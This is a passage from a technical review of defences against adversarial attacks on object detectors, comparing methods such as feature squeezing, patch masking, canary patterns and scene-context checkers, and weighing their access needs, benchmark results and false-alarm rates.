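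AdROD doesn't protect against appearing attacks, which make the detector report objects that aren't there. Wu and colleagues suggest that a defence against these attacks would need some way to verify that an object exists, or "contextual reasoning".

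## Which context-agnostic defences leave the detector as it is?

Some context-agnostic defences simplify the image and check whether the predictions change. Others remove suspected patches before the detector runs, or test how the detector reacts to added objects and to cropping. All of these can leave the detector's weights unchanged, and their designers often say that they work with pre-trained detectors. However, several still need access to the detector's gradients during development.

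### Comparing predictions before and after simplifying the image

Feature squeezing relies on real objects surviving a loss of fine detail better than small perturbations do.

One way to simplify an image is to reduce its bit depth, the number of bits that store each colour value. Ordinary images use 8 bits, which allow 256 levels. If x is a colour value scaled to between 0 and 1, its i-bit version is

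xᵢ = round(x · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

Reducing pixel values to 3 bits leaves only eight levels, about 36 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A pixel value of 190 becomes 0.745 when scaled to the range 0 to 1. Multiplying by 7 gives 5.22, which rounds to 5, and 5/7 corresponds to 182 on the original scale. If an attacker raises the value to 198, the product is 5.44, which also rounds to 5. Both values become 182, so the perturbation disappears.

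This doesn't always work. A value of 200 also becomes 182, but 208 becomes 219, so rounding turns a difference of 8 into one of 37. If pixel values were evenly spread, about 22% of them would cross a boundary when raised by 8. Squeezing therefore disrupts the attacker's pattern but doesn't restore the clean image. Using fewer bits removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image's detail.

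The other common method is smoothing. A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If a 3×3 block has an altered value of 160 at its centre, surrounded by 118, 119, 120, 120, 121, 121, 122 and 123, the filter changes the 160 to 121. This works well on noise that varies from one pixel to the next. Inside a large patch, however, most neighbourhoods contain only patch pixels, so the filter blurs the pattern but leaves its larger shapes.

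For a classifier, a simple measure of disagreement is the total change in the class probabilities:

d = Σₖ |pₖ(original) − pₖ(simplified)|

Suppose a classifier gives an altered stop sign a probability of 0.90 for "speed limit", 0.05 for "stop sign" and 0.05 for everything else. After squeezing, the probabilities are 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, so the absolute differences add up to d = 0.70 + 0.65 + 0.05 = 1.40, out of a possible 2. For a clean sign, d might be 0.10. An operator can set the threshold using clean images alone, for example so that only 5% of them exceed it. With several kinds of squeezing, the checker can use the largest d.

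In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) credit such methods with needing no labelled attacks, though the settings must be chosen carefully. A detector returns a list of boxes instead of one set of probabilities, so feature squeezing must first match the boxes from the original and simplified images. An object that appears only in the simplified image may have been hidden by an attack, but one that disappears from it may just have been too small to survive the blurring. Li and colleagues avoided matching boxes by running a separate classifier on cropped objects.

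### Masking patches before the detector runs

Since a patch occupies a limited area, a defence can try to find that area and blank it out. *Adversarial Pixel Masking* (Chiang, Chan and Wu, 2021) does this with a second network placed in front of the detector. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the defence multiplies the image by these numbers. The suspected patch gets values near 0, which turn it black, while the rest of the image gets values near 1 and stays almost unchanged.

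The training objective is a version of the min-max objective in adversarial training:

min over ξ of E[ max over p of L(f(x′ ⊙ g(x′; ξ); θ), y) ]

Here x′ is the image with patch p on it, g is the mask network with weights ξ, and f is the detector with weights θ. In each training step, the attacker first improves the patch over several gradient steps. The engineer then adjusts ξ to reduce the detector's loss on the masked image, leaving θ fixed. The network isn't given the patch's location. It learns to mask the patch and leave clean pixels alone because both lower the detector's loss.

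Both steps need gradients that pass through the detector. Chiang and colleagues describe the method as agnostic to the detector's architecture and weights, which is true in that the same steps work for different detectors. But a developer can't carry out these steps with a product that returns only boxes and labels. It might be possible to train the mask network on an open detector and use it with a closed one, but this is a harder test than training and testing with the same detector.

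Chiang and colleagues tested the method with YOLOv3 on COCO and on INRIA, a small collection of pedestrian photographs. They compared it with adversarial training and with local gradient smoothing, which looks for unusually sharp changes in pixel values and smooths them. These are the mAP scores, with the number of steps used to optimise the test patches:

| Defence | COCO, clean | COCO, 30 steps | INRIA, clean | INRIA, 100 steps |
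|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 26.1 | 87.4 | 0.0 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 48.9 | 44.0 | 86.7 | 73.3 |
| Adversarial training | 51.6 | 41.9 | 88.9 | 48.6 |
| Adversarial pixel masking | 52.0 | 46.8 | 87.8 | 88.3 |

The high INRIA scores for pixel masking come from a version that also retrained the detector. Chiang and colleagues did this because INRIA has only 614 training images, and the attacked images served as extra training data. With the detector's weights fixed, mAP was 83.0 on clean images and 82.0 against 30-step patches, compared with 87.8 and 89.4 when the weights could change. The fixed version is a large improvement on the undefended detector, which scored 0.5 against the same attack, but it scores about four points lower than the undefended detector on clean images. Accuracy can fall even when the weights stay fixed, because the mask can cover something the detector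 needs.

The mask network also worked against smooth patches, which reduced local gradient smoothing's score on INRIA from 73.3 to 58.5. Patches with a different size, shape or position from those in training lowered the mask network's score from 88.6 to between 81.0 and 82.5. It sometimes left part of a patch visible or covered people near the edge of the picture.

Segment and Complete, another patch remover, trains a segmentation network to mark patch pixels, using images where the patches' true locations are known. The defence then extends the marked area to a complete patch shape and masks it. Someone has to produce the training patches by attacking a detector, but the training can use a stored collection. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) retrained the network in this way on 56,400 stored images. With such a collection, Segment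 and Complete can be trained without the gradients of the detector it will protect, unlike adversarial pixel masking.

### A common test for eleven patch defences

Zheng and colleagues built that image collection for the broadest comparison of patch defences so far, which covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Earlier papers had used different patches, placements and settings, so their scores weren't comparable. The collection combines 94 kinds of patch with photographs from INRIA and COCO to produce 94,000 images, split 60:40 between training and testing. Each patch was optimised with full knowledge of the detector it attacks.

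The main comparison uses patches that hide people from detectors. It measures AP for the "person" class at an overlap of 0.5, after the defence has processed the image. The second column below shows the average AP over all detectors, and the third shows the lowest AP in any test.

| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
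| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 s |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 s |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 s |
| Segment and Complete | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
| Z-Mask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12 s |

NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that don't resemble ordinary images. It has the best scores and is among the fastest. PAD is almost as accurate on average, but it takes half a minute per image because it relies on a large segmentation model. Z-Mask needs access to the inside of the network, where it looks for unusually strong activations, while NutNet works on the image.

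The best defences also helped on newer architectures. DDETR, the only transformer-based detector in the test, had the lowest undefended score, 4.6. PAD and NutNet both raised it to about 67, although they scored above 80 on several other detectors.

How accurately a defence located patches was a poor guide to how well it protected the detector. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but the fewest attacks succeeded against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. This makes sense because removing the right part of a patch may be enough to disable it, while covering the whole patch may not help if half the person behind it is covered too. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging defences by AP for the attacked object, whereas several earlier papers had reported only how accurately their defences found patches.

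Most defences barely improved AP against patches that look like natural images, such as a dog, and Segment and Complete missed these patches almost entirely. Zheng and colleagues attribute the failures to the training data, because the natural-looking patches differ statistically from the patches that the defences had learned to recognise. The usual explanation was that natural-looking patches lack high-frequency detail, meaning sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in such detail between natural-looking and other patches.

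However, the natural-looking patches were also weak attacks. Without any defence, AP for people was 71 to 73, compared with 34 to 44 for three less natural kinds. With Segment and Complete as the defence, AP was 73 for one natural-looking patch but only 49 for T-SEA, an ordinary patch attack. The natural-looking patches were harder to find but did less harm, so it is less worrying if a defence improves AP only slightly against them.

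Retraining on the new collection raised AP by an average of 15.1 points across three defences and seven attacks, which supports the training-data explanation. Two of the attacks were absent from the training images. Against one of these, Segment and Complete improved from 4.2 to 71.3, which accounts for about a fifth of the total gain, but Ad-YOLO improved only from 18.3 to 22.4. More varied training therefore doesn't help every defence equally.

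The two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, needed a separate test because their guarantees assume a limited number and size of patches. Against a single T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, they achieved an AP of about 69, compared with 32 without a defence and 87 with NutNet. Their guarantees also cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, which this comparison doesn't measure.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and took 540 pictures at different distances, angles and light levels. Defences that had done well on the digital images generally did well on these pictures, except PAD, which tended to misidentify people as patches and remove them. In their tests, adaptive attacks easily bypassed some of the defences.

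### Patch defences that need no training

Training-free defences try to avoid this dependence on training patches. One of them is SaliSAM, which Pikoulis and colleagues describe in the GuardAI report. It works in four steps:

1. Run the detector on the image and extract its internal feature maps.
2. Mark the areas where the features respond most strongly, using several thresholds.
3. Divide the whole image into segments with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, and keep the segments that overlap the marked areas.
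4. Fill the selected segments with plausible new content and run the detector again.

Pikoulis and colleagues compared SaliSAM with Saliuitl, an earlier patch remover, using YOLOv2 as the detector. For single patches, SaliSAM repaired 86% of successfully attacked images on INRIA, compared with 78% for Saliuitl, and 56% compared with 46% on PASCAL VOC. SaliSAM did better in seven of eight tests, all except the one with two patches at once on INRIA. But it also spoiled the predictions on more clean images, 1.0% against none on INRIA and 2.4% against 1.2% on VOC. The pipeline treats every image as if it might contain a patch, and Pikoulis and colleagues plan to add a check that runs first.

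SaliSAM needs access to the detector's internals but no training. In the four-level scheme, it belongs with SCEME among the defences that read the detector's internal features without changing its weights.

A vision-language model can check an image for adversarial patches without access to the detector. Kazoom and colleagues start with a database of known patches and images containing them. A separate network turns each cell of a grid over the new image into a list of numbers, and a search finds the most similar entries in the database. The vision-language model then receives the image and examples from the search, and predicts whether the image contains a patch. Kazoom and colleagues call this "context-aware", but the context is the examples in the prompt, not the scene.

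Accuracy depends heavily on the examples. On APRICOT, a collection of 873 photographs of printed patches, Google's Gemini 2.0 was right in 56% to 63% of cases without examples, depending on the patch size, slightly worse than the 57% to 70% for the similarity search alone. With four examples, Gemini's accuracy rose to between 94% and 98%. The best open model, UI-TARS-72B, reached 92% to 96%.

These results are weak evidence that the checker can protect a detector. The other experiments used image classifiers, with a test set of 400 images, half of them attacked. The database also included patches from one of the two attacks used in those experiments. Every APRICOT photograph contains a patch, so accuracy on those photographs can't measure how often the checker would raise false alarms. The database serves much the same purpose as training data, although adding a new patch to it is far easier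 than retraining a network. Speed is another obstacle, and Kazoom and colleagues list real-time use as future work.

### Adding test objects to the image

A different approach is to add patterns to the image and check how the detector's output changes. *Fight Fire with Fire*, by Feng, Li and colleagues, uses two kinds of small pattern, called canaries and woodpeckers. A canary is a picture of an object, such as a zebra, that the detector should recognise easily unless there is an adversarial patch nearby. A woodpecker counteracts the patch so that the detector can detect the hidden object again.

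Both have to be placed near the hidden object, whose position is unknown. Feng and colleagues noticed that an adversarial patch usually pushes an object's score below the detection threshold without reducing it to zero. YOLOv2, for example, discards boxes with an objectness score below 0.5. A box that scores between 0.05 and 0.5 may therefore belong to a hidden person. The combined check goes as follows:

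1. Run the detector and collect the low-scoring boxes in this range. If there are none, accept the image.
2. Put a canary in or next to each box and run the detector again. If it misses any canary, raise an alarm.
3. Otherwise, replace the canaries with woodpeckers and run the detector a third time. If a new person appears, raise an alarm.

Like feature squeezing, the woodpecker step compares the output before and after a change to the image. When it succeeds, it also shows where the hidden person is.

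To make a canary, Feng and colleagues start with an ordinary picture of a zebra and adjust its pixels to minimise

L_canary = 2 · L_clean − L_attacked

Each term is the detector's loss on the canary, which is low when the detector finds it. The canary should be easy to find in clean images and hard to find in attacked ones. The factor of 2 keeps it from becoming so fragile that the detector misses it in clean images too. A woodpecker starts as random noise and is trained with the objective L_clean + L_attacked, where the loss is now measured on the people in the image. For YOLOv2, training used only 120 attacked images and 120 clean ones.

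Feng and colleagues tested five detectors on 6,071 clean images and 8,760 attacked images, 1,960 of which were photographs of printed patches. They report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. "Familiar" attacks are those used to make the canaries and woodpeckers, and to retrain Segment and Complete for the comparison.

| Checker | F1, familiar attacks | F1, unfamiliar attacks | False positive rate |
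|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.953 | 0.926 | 4.9% |
| Woodpecker | 0.895 | 0.873 | 1.4% |
| Canary and woodpecker | 0.961 | 0.947 | 5.5% |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.814 | 0.716 | 28.2% |
| Segment and Complete | 0.828 | 0.037 | 0.4% |

Canaries differ sharply from Segment and Complete on unfamiliar attacks. Segment and Complete's segmentation network has to recognise a patch by its appearance, which varies between attacks, while a canary responds to the patch's effect on the detector. Feng and colleagues suggest that different attacks disturb the detector in similar ways.

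The false positive rate of 5.5% is high for a system that checks every frame of a video, and it probably depends on the scene. Only 15.5% of the clean images contained a low-scoring box and so received a canary. The canary check raised false alarms on 4.9% of all clean images, which is nearly a third of those that received a canary. Streets with many distant or partly covered people might produce far more low-scoring boxes than the test images did.

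Each canary or woodpecker also protects a particular class of object. Protecting bicycles with a canary made for people lowered the F1 score from 0.920 to 0.786. The whole check takes about a tenth of a second. An operator can randomly vary the patterns and their positions to make adaptive attacks harder.

Feng and colleagues' method analyses the output of an unmodified detector, but that output has to include low-scoring boxes that a packaged product may discard. Making the canaries and woodpeckers also requires gradients from the detector.

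### Objects that disappear in the full image

Cropping can reveal a hidden object without any specially made patterns. *We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021) relies on the fact that YOLO can often recognise a person from a small part of the body. If it finds a person in a crop, it should still find them in a larger one. With an adversarial patch, the detector may recognise the person from their legs in a small crop, then lose them once the crop includes enough of the patch.

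Their algorithm starts with one of the 361 blocks into which YOLO divides the image, choosing the one with the highest probability for "person". It then enlarges the crop step by step and runs the detector each time. Until the detector finds a person, the crop grows towards blocks where a person is likely. After that, it grows towards the most visually complex blocks, because a patch usually packs a lot of detail into a small area. The measure of complexity is the two-dimensional entropy

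H = −Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the share of pixels in a block that have value i and whose neighbours have an average value of j. A plain wall has low entropy because nearly all its pixels fall into a few combinations. If the detector reports a person at one step and not at the next, the checker raises an alarm. For images with several people, the sign of an attack is a fall in the number detected.

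Liang and colleagues caught 95 of 100 attacked images with no false alarms on 100 clean ones. They also caught all 20 images from a separate attack that prints the pattern on a T-shirt, without adjusting any settings. These samples are small, and the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The check takes about 1.5 seconds per image because it runs the detector many times, so Liang and colleagues suggest using it on a sample of video frames.

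The assumption behind the check isn't always true of clean images. A coat on a hook may look like a person in a tight crop, and the detector may correctly drop that label when the image includes the rest of the room. The checker would then flag a helpful use of scene context as an attack. This may be more common in cluttered indoor scenes than the results suggest.

The method needs no training or gradients. It uses YOLO's class probability for each block, which isn't part of the final list of boxes, but only to choose a good starting point and direction. A slower version could try crops from all over the image and would need only the detector's ordinary output.

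Liang and colleagues also built a faster patch remover that takes 85 milliseconds. It uses gradients to find the pixels that contribute most to the "person" class and colours the top 15% grey. Unexpectedly, these pixels tend to be in the patch. Greying them made 46 of 50 hidden people detectable again. Unlike adversarial pixel masking, the method needs the detector's gradients for every image it processes.

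### Access while running and access while building

The four levels of access describe what a defence needs while it is running. For someone choosing a defence, what it takes to build one can matter just as much:

| Defence | Access to the detector while running | Needed to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Input and output | Clean images for the threshold |
| Adversarial pixel masking, weights fixed | Input only | The detector's gradients |
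| Segment and Complete | Input only | Images with marked patches |
| SaliSAM | Internal feature maps | Existing segmentation model |
| Vision-language check | None | Database of known patches |
| Canary and woodpecker | Input and low-scoring boxes | The detector's gradients and attacked images |
| Growing crops | Input, output and block probabilities | A few settings |

A company that trains its own detector can easily supply gradients, so it can use all seven defences. A customer who buys a camera with a built-in detector usually can't get gradients, feature maps or low-scoring boxes, and may not be able to change the image before the detector receives it. In that case, the only option may be a separate checker that works from a copy of the image, such as the vision-language check.

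A defence built using a detector's gradients is also specific to that detector. Feng and colleagues made separate canaries for each of their five detectors, and the best canary size ranged from 60×60 to 120×120 pixels. A team that replaces its detector would have to repeat this work, as it would with SCEME.

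## What is gained and lost by leaving the detector untouched?

A checker that leaves the detector untouched can't reduce the detector's accuracy on clean images, and if it reads only the output, it can keep working when somebody replaces the detector. But it has less information to work with. In 2021, Yin and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much this matters, comparing SCENE-BERT with SCEME and feature squeezing.

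### The 2021 comparison

None of the three checkers changes the detector's weights, and only SCEME reads the detector's internal features. Yin and colleagues used pretrained versions of Faster R-CNN and YOLO on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. They attacked both detectors with an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, using a perturbation budget of 10 (out of 255) over the whole image. Between 78% and 96% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the detector, the dataset and the goal. The attacker knew everything about the detector but did not try to evade the checkers.

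To compare the methods, Yin and colleagues needed one suspicion score per image, which SCENE-BERT already produces. For SCEME, they took the highest reconstruction error among the region proposals. For feature squeezing, they ran the detector on the original and squeezed images and matched overlapping boxes. Two matched boxes with different labels get the maximum distance of 1, and so does an object that appears only in the squeezed image. The image's score is the largest distance for any object.

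These are the ROC-AUC values:

| Dataset and detector | Checker | Miscategorisation | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | Feature squeezing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| VOC, YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| VOC, YOLO | Feature squeezing | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
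| COCO, Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | Feature squeezing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| COCO, YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| COCO, YOLO | Feature squeezing | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Against miscategorisation and appearing attacks, SCENE-BERT beat feature squeezing in all eight tests, by 0.11 to 0.36. Against hiding attacks, it lost three of four tests. Yin and colleagues mention only the two losses on COCO. The third, on VOC with YOLO, was by 0.01, which is practically a tie. Feature squeezing probably does better here because a hidden object can reappear when squeezing disrupts the perturbation, while SCENE-BERT receives only the objects the detector still finds.

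Averaged over the three attacks, SCENE-BERT was about 9% worse than SCEME. Yin and colleagues describe it as "only 5% worse", which is fair for the miscategorisation results, and it did slightly better than SCEME on appearing attacks. On hiding attacks, however, SCENE-BERT rated a random clean image as more suspicious than a random attacked one about 26% of the time, compared with 5% for SCEME.

### Why region features help to find hidden objects

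Yin and colleagues attribute SCEME's lead to its richer features, such as information about the background and the whole scene. The richer features do seem to be the reason, but scene information probably contributes little. In Li and colleagues' 2020 experiments, explicit context added less than 0.01 to SCEME's ROC-AUC against digital hiding attacks.

A more likely explanation is that SCEME can still examine the hidden object's location. If an attack hides a horse, Faster R-CNN's first stage almost always still proposes a region there, but the second stage labels it as background. The region's feature still differs from that of ordinary grass or sky, so SCEME's background auto-encoder reconstructs it poorly. SCENE-BERT, by contrast, receives no word for that region.

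If this is right, a better language model wouldn't close the gap, because the missing information isn't in the list of labels. A longer list might help, since some detectors can be set to return their low-scoring boxes, and a hidden object may be among them.

Using the detector's features can also make a checker miss attacks. Yin and colleagues show two attacks that SCENE-BERT caught and SCEME missed, which changed a bird's label to "boat" and a horse's to "dining table". They suspect that SCEME's auto-encoders relied more on the object's appearance than on its surroundings. An operator with access to the features could therefore run both checkers, but this would produce more false alarms. Two checkers that each flag 1% of clean images would together flag up to 2%.

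### What the comparison leaves open

Feature squeezing, the only context-agnostic defence in the comparison, was designed for image classifiers, and its results depend heavily on how it is adapted to detection. On VOC with Faster R-CNN, it scored between 0.60 and 0.72 against digital attacks in 2020, when Li and colleagues applied it to a separate classifier, but only 0.52 or 0.53 in 2021. The area the attacker perturbed also changed between the two papers, so the adaptation may not explain the whole difference. Either way, beating this baseline doesn't show that context checks beat context-agnostic defences in general.

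The two papers also differ in that Li and colleagues test whether a checker can tell attacked regions from clean ones, while Yin and colleagues test whether it can tell attacked images from clean ones. The second task can be much harder for a checker that examines every region, because each region is another chance for a false alarm. If SCEME had an independent 1% chance of flagging each clean region, about 95% of clean images with 300 proposals would contain at least one flagged region. Yet SCEME's ROC-AUC on VOC was hardly lower for whole images than for regions, perhaps because errors within an image are correlated, or because noise across the whole image disturbs many regions at once.

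SCEME has no COCO results in the 2021 paper because some categories have too few examples to train an auto-encoder. The most interesting comparison is therefore missing, since SCENE-BERT performs worst against hiding attacks on COCO. Li and colleagues' region-level score of 0.984 for hiding attacks suggests that SCEME would do far better. A test limited to these attacks could have relied mainly on the background auto-encoder, which has plenty of training data.

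The comparison probably also understates SCEME's advantage in ordinary use, because it leaves out single-object images, which SCEME can check and SCENE-BERT can't.

### Comparisons with newer defences

Nobody seems to have tested SCENE-BERT against a newer defence. The benchmark of 11 patch defences by Zheng and colleagues doesn't include a scene-context check. SCEME does appear in one later comparison. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a checker for video that reads only the output of a detector and a tracker (software that links an object's boxes from frame to frame).

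PercepGuard checks whether an object moves like the class the detector assigned to it. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, receives the object's boxes from successive frames and predicts a class from their positions, shapes and movement. If an attack makes the detector label a car as a person, the box is still wide and moves like a car. The network predicts "car", and the mismatch raises an alarm.

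Man and colleagues report that PercepGuard caught up to 99% of patch attacks in recordings of real traffic, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. In road experiments with patterns from a screen or a projector, it caught 43 of 45 attacks. They also report a better trade-off between true and false alarms than SCEME's.

So a checker that uses only the detector's output can beat one that uses internal features, at least when the output covers several frames. SCEME is at a disadvantage in this test because it checks each frame separately. PercepGuard also covers only miscategorisation, so it does not address the hiding attacks where SCEME's lead was largest. It would presumably struggle with the altered stop sign too, because stop signs and speed limit signs are both stationary.

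Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, also try to correct the label. Their system uses the camera images and the detector's output to estimate each object's size, texture and motion in three dimensions. It combines these estimates with rules about how objects interact, for example that vehicles slow down at stop signs. A statistical model called a conditional random field then finds the most plausible labels for all the objects together. If the detector's label for an object differs from the most plausible one, the system can replace the detector's label.

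Yu and colleagues report that PhySense, which they also tried in a Tesla Model 3, detected and corrected over 99% of miscategorised objects. Its ability to correct errors weakens the usual argument for hardening the detector, which is that a separate checker can only raise an alarm. But PhySense is a much larger system than SCENE-BERT, with several trained components specific to road traffic, and it works only if the detector has found the object.

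### Running costs

SCENE-BERT runs its language model once for each object the detector reports, so an average COCO image needs about eight runs on a very short sentence. SCEME processes every region proposal. With 300 proposals, its graph has almost 90,000 directed links between regions, and its auto-encoders reconstruct about six million numbers.

Yin and colleagues conclude that SCENE-BERT is faster, but give no timings. The difference may be smaller in practice than one would expect from these numbers, because a graphics processor can handle many regions at once and SCEME reuses features the detector has already computed. Feature squeezing requires at least one extra run of the detector for every image.

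Yu and colleagues consider image-cleaning defences too slow for real-time driving. This is true of PAD, but probably not of NutNet, which was the most effective defence in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark and one of the fastest. ObjectSeeker, which comes with a guarantee, tests possible patch positions exhaustively, so its computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches it has to allow for.

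Output checks can also be slow. Yu and colleagues found that a straightforward version of PhySense was too slow, so they had to divide the work into parallel tasks.

### Work after a detector update

The cost of maintaining a defence depends on what changes:

| Change to the detector | SCENE-BERT | SCEME | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, same labels | Check the threshold | Retrain the graph model and all auto-encoders | Repeat the training |
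| YOLO replaces Faster R-CNN | Check the threshold | Design a new checker | Repeat the training |
| One new category | Retrain with nine new words | Retrain, with one more auto-encoder | Repeat the training |

SCENE-BERT's threshold needs checking when the detector is replaced, because a new detector makes different mistakes on clean images. The 2021 results suggest this is a minor job, since replacing the detector never changed SCENE-BERT's ROC-AUC by more than 0.03. Feature squeezing also works with either detector, but its ROC-AUC changed by as much as 0.27. A checker that can be paired with a new detector may therefore not work equally well with it, so a team should repeat its tests after each detector update.

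### How many alarms are real?

Real attacks are presumably rare, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. In Li and colleagues' stop-sign study, SCEME caught 74% of altered signs at a false positive rate of 1%. If SCEME checked a million stop signs once each at those rates, and 1 in 10,000 was under attack (an invented figure), it would catch 74 of the 100 attacked signs. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 clean signs, which is 9,999 false alarms, or about 135 for every true one.

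In general, if π is the share of signs under attack, R the recall and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

which is about 0.7% here. A stricter threshold makes each alarm more credible but misses more attacks:

| False positive rate | Recall | True alarms per million signs | False alarms per million signs | True alarms per 100 false ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
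| 0.1% | 54% | 54 | 1,000 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 74% | 74 | 9,999 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 93% | 93 | 99,990 | 0.09 |

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.005% if recall stayed at 54%. PercepGuard has the same problem despite its 99% recall. With a false positive rate of 5% and the same share of attacked objects, it would raise about one true alarm for every 500 false ones.

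In video, if a clean sign is in view for 30 frames and each frame has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the sign has about a 26% chance of triggering at least one. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but by less than if errors were independent, because consecutive frames look alike and tend to produce the same mistakes.

Whether these rates are acceptable depends on what an alarm does. Ten thousand false alarms per million signs may be tolerable if each one only saves a picture for later review, but not if it makes a car brake. Attacks may also make up a much larger share of inputs in some places, such as at a security camera that somebody has a reason to evade.

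The case for adversarial training is also weaker when attacks are rare, because the training makes the detector less accurate on clean images. With the robust backbone in Li, Chen and Hu's experiment, Faster R-CNN lost 10.7 mAP points on clean images and gained 32.1 under the classification attack. If a point were worth the same in both cases, the gain would outweigh the loss only if more than a quarter of all images were under attack. If 1 in 10,000 were, a point under attack would have to be worth more than 3,000 times as much as a point on clean images. This is possible, because mAP is a crude measure of harm and an attacker can choose the most dangerous moment, but it is unlikely in most uses.

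### Choosing by level of access

A customer using a closed commercial detector has only the image and the detector's output. If the output includes boxes and labels, a check like SCENE-BERT is feasible, provided somebody can train it on the detector's categories. For video, the customer could add a tracker and a check like PercepGuard. Neither check helps much against hiding attacks, so if these are the main worry, the customer needs a defence that works on the image, such as feature squeezing or a patch remover. To use feature squeezing, the customer must be able to submit an image twice. A patch remover requires being able to change the image before the detector receives it.

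*AD²* (2026) points out that end-to-end driving systems, which go from sensor data to driving decisions without a separate detection step, don't provide the boxes or scores that many checkers need. It proposes checking consistency across space and time instead, which requires neither.

Sometimes the operator can inspect the detector but not alter it, for example because a regulator has approved it with fixed weights. SCEME suits this case well because it leaves the detector's output unchanged, and having to retrain SCEME after each detector update hardly matters if updates are rare. A patch remover is less suitable. It leaves the weights unchanged but alters the images the detector receives, so the detector may no longer perform as it did in the approval tests. The detector's approval also may not cover a vehicle that brakes whenever a new checker raises an alarm.

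DetectorGuard is another option for a fixed detector if the threat is a patch that hides objects. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, it performs almost identically to an ordinary detector on clean images, and its guarantee covers any attack within its assumptions. But the guarantee applies only to certain objects and does not cover miscategorisation or appearing attacks.

A team that trains its own detector can use any of these defences, including a robust backbone. Retraining SCEME mostly takes computing time, since it can run automatically after each new version of the detector. If the team releases versions too often for that, it could use SCENE-BERT, which is nearly as effective as SCEME against miscategorisation and appearing attacks, and add a separate image-based check for hidden objects. Given the base rates, it makes sense to measure how much performance a hardened detector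 loses on clean images before adopting it, and to decide what should happen after an alarm before installing a checker.

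## When does scene context mislead?

A context check relies on attacks producing odd scenes and clean images producing normal ones. It can fail when a wrong label suits its surroundings, the image contains too little to compare, a real scene is unusual, or one false label makes a correct label next to it look wrong. Some researchers also consider a detector's reliance on context a weakness in itself.

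### Wrong labels that fit the scene

SCENE-BERT can't catch an attack that makes the detector label a bus as a car, because buses and cars appear on the same streets and in the same parts of the picture. Yin and colleagues noticed such misses in their results. They reply that a context check can work alongside checks that examine each object individually, and that attacks that fit the scene are likely to be "less disruptive". An autonomous vehicle that mistakes a bus for a car will probably still avoid it, but one that mistakes a speed limit sign for a stop sign in the middle of a road could cause a disaster.

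The bus example is convincing, but it doesn't generalise. A wrong label can name something that usually occurs in the scene and still cause harm, depending on what the system does with it. A fire hydrant belongs on a street as much as a pedestrian does, and both are COCO categories. A vehicle that mistakes a pedestrian for a hydrant will predict that the pedestrian stays still. Similarly, an 80 km/h sign looks normal beside many roads where the limit is 50.

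The most harmful error may leave a list of objects that looks normal. Saha and colleagues argue that failing to detect pedestrians can be worse than reporting many false ones, but a street scene with no pedestrians looks ordinary. It is therefore hard to dismiss SCENE-BERT's near-chance result for hiding attacks on COCO as a failure on harmless cases.

The second reply is stronger when the attacker wants one particular effect. The check rules out most false labels, and the rest may not achieve that effect. An operator can estimate this in advance by listing the pairs of labels that occur in the same scenes but call for different actions. If the list is short, the gap may be tolerable, although an informed attacker would look for these pairs.

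As for the first reply, SCEME already combines context with each object's appearance. Li and colleagues report a ROC-AUC above 0.90 on PASCAL VOC for all 20 categories and for background, so the method did not fail completely for any false label. But each figure averages over many original objects. The auto-encoder for cars might easily detect an altered sheep but miss an altered bus, which looks much more like a car.

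### Too few objects to compare

A check on the list of labels needs at least two objects, and many photographs have only one. For one experiment, Zlotnikov and colleagues selected 1,079 single-object images (22%) from a set of 4,952 COCO photographs, using only 30 of the 80 categories. COCO's designers deliberately collected cluttered scenes, so the share could be higher elsewhere.

The number of objects in a scene also overstates how much context there is to check a label against. Ten cars in a car park provide little more information about the scene than two. People appear with almost every kind of object, so a person next to a mislabelled object is weak evidence against the label.

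SCEME works well on single-object images, with a ROC-AUC of 0.994 on VOC and 0.991 on COCO for digital hiding attacks, and 0.986 and 0.993 for physical miscategorisation. However, Li and colleagues say that when there are few relations between objects, SCEME relies mainly on appearance and on the agreement between overlapping regions. Its success in sparse scenes therefore supports examining the detector's features rather than using scene context.

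### Clean scenes that are unusual

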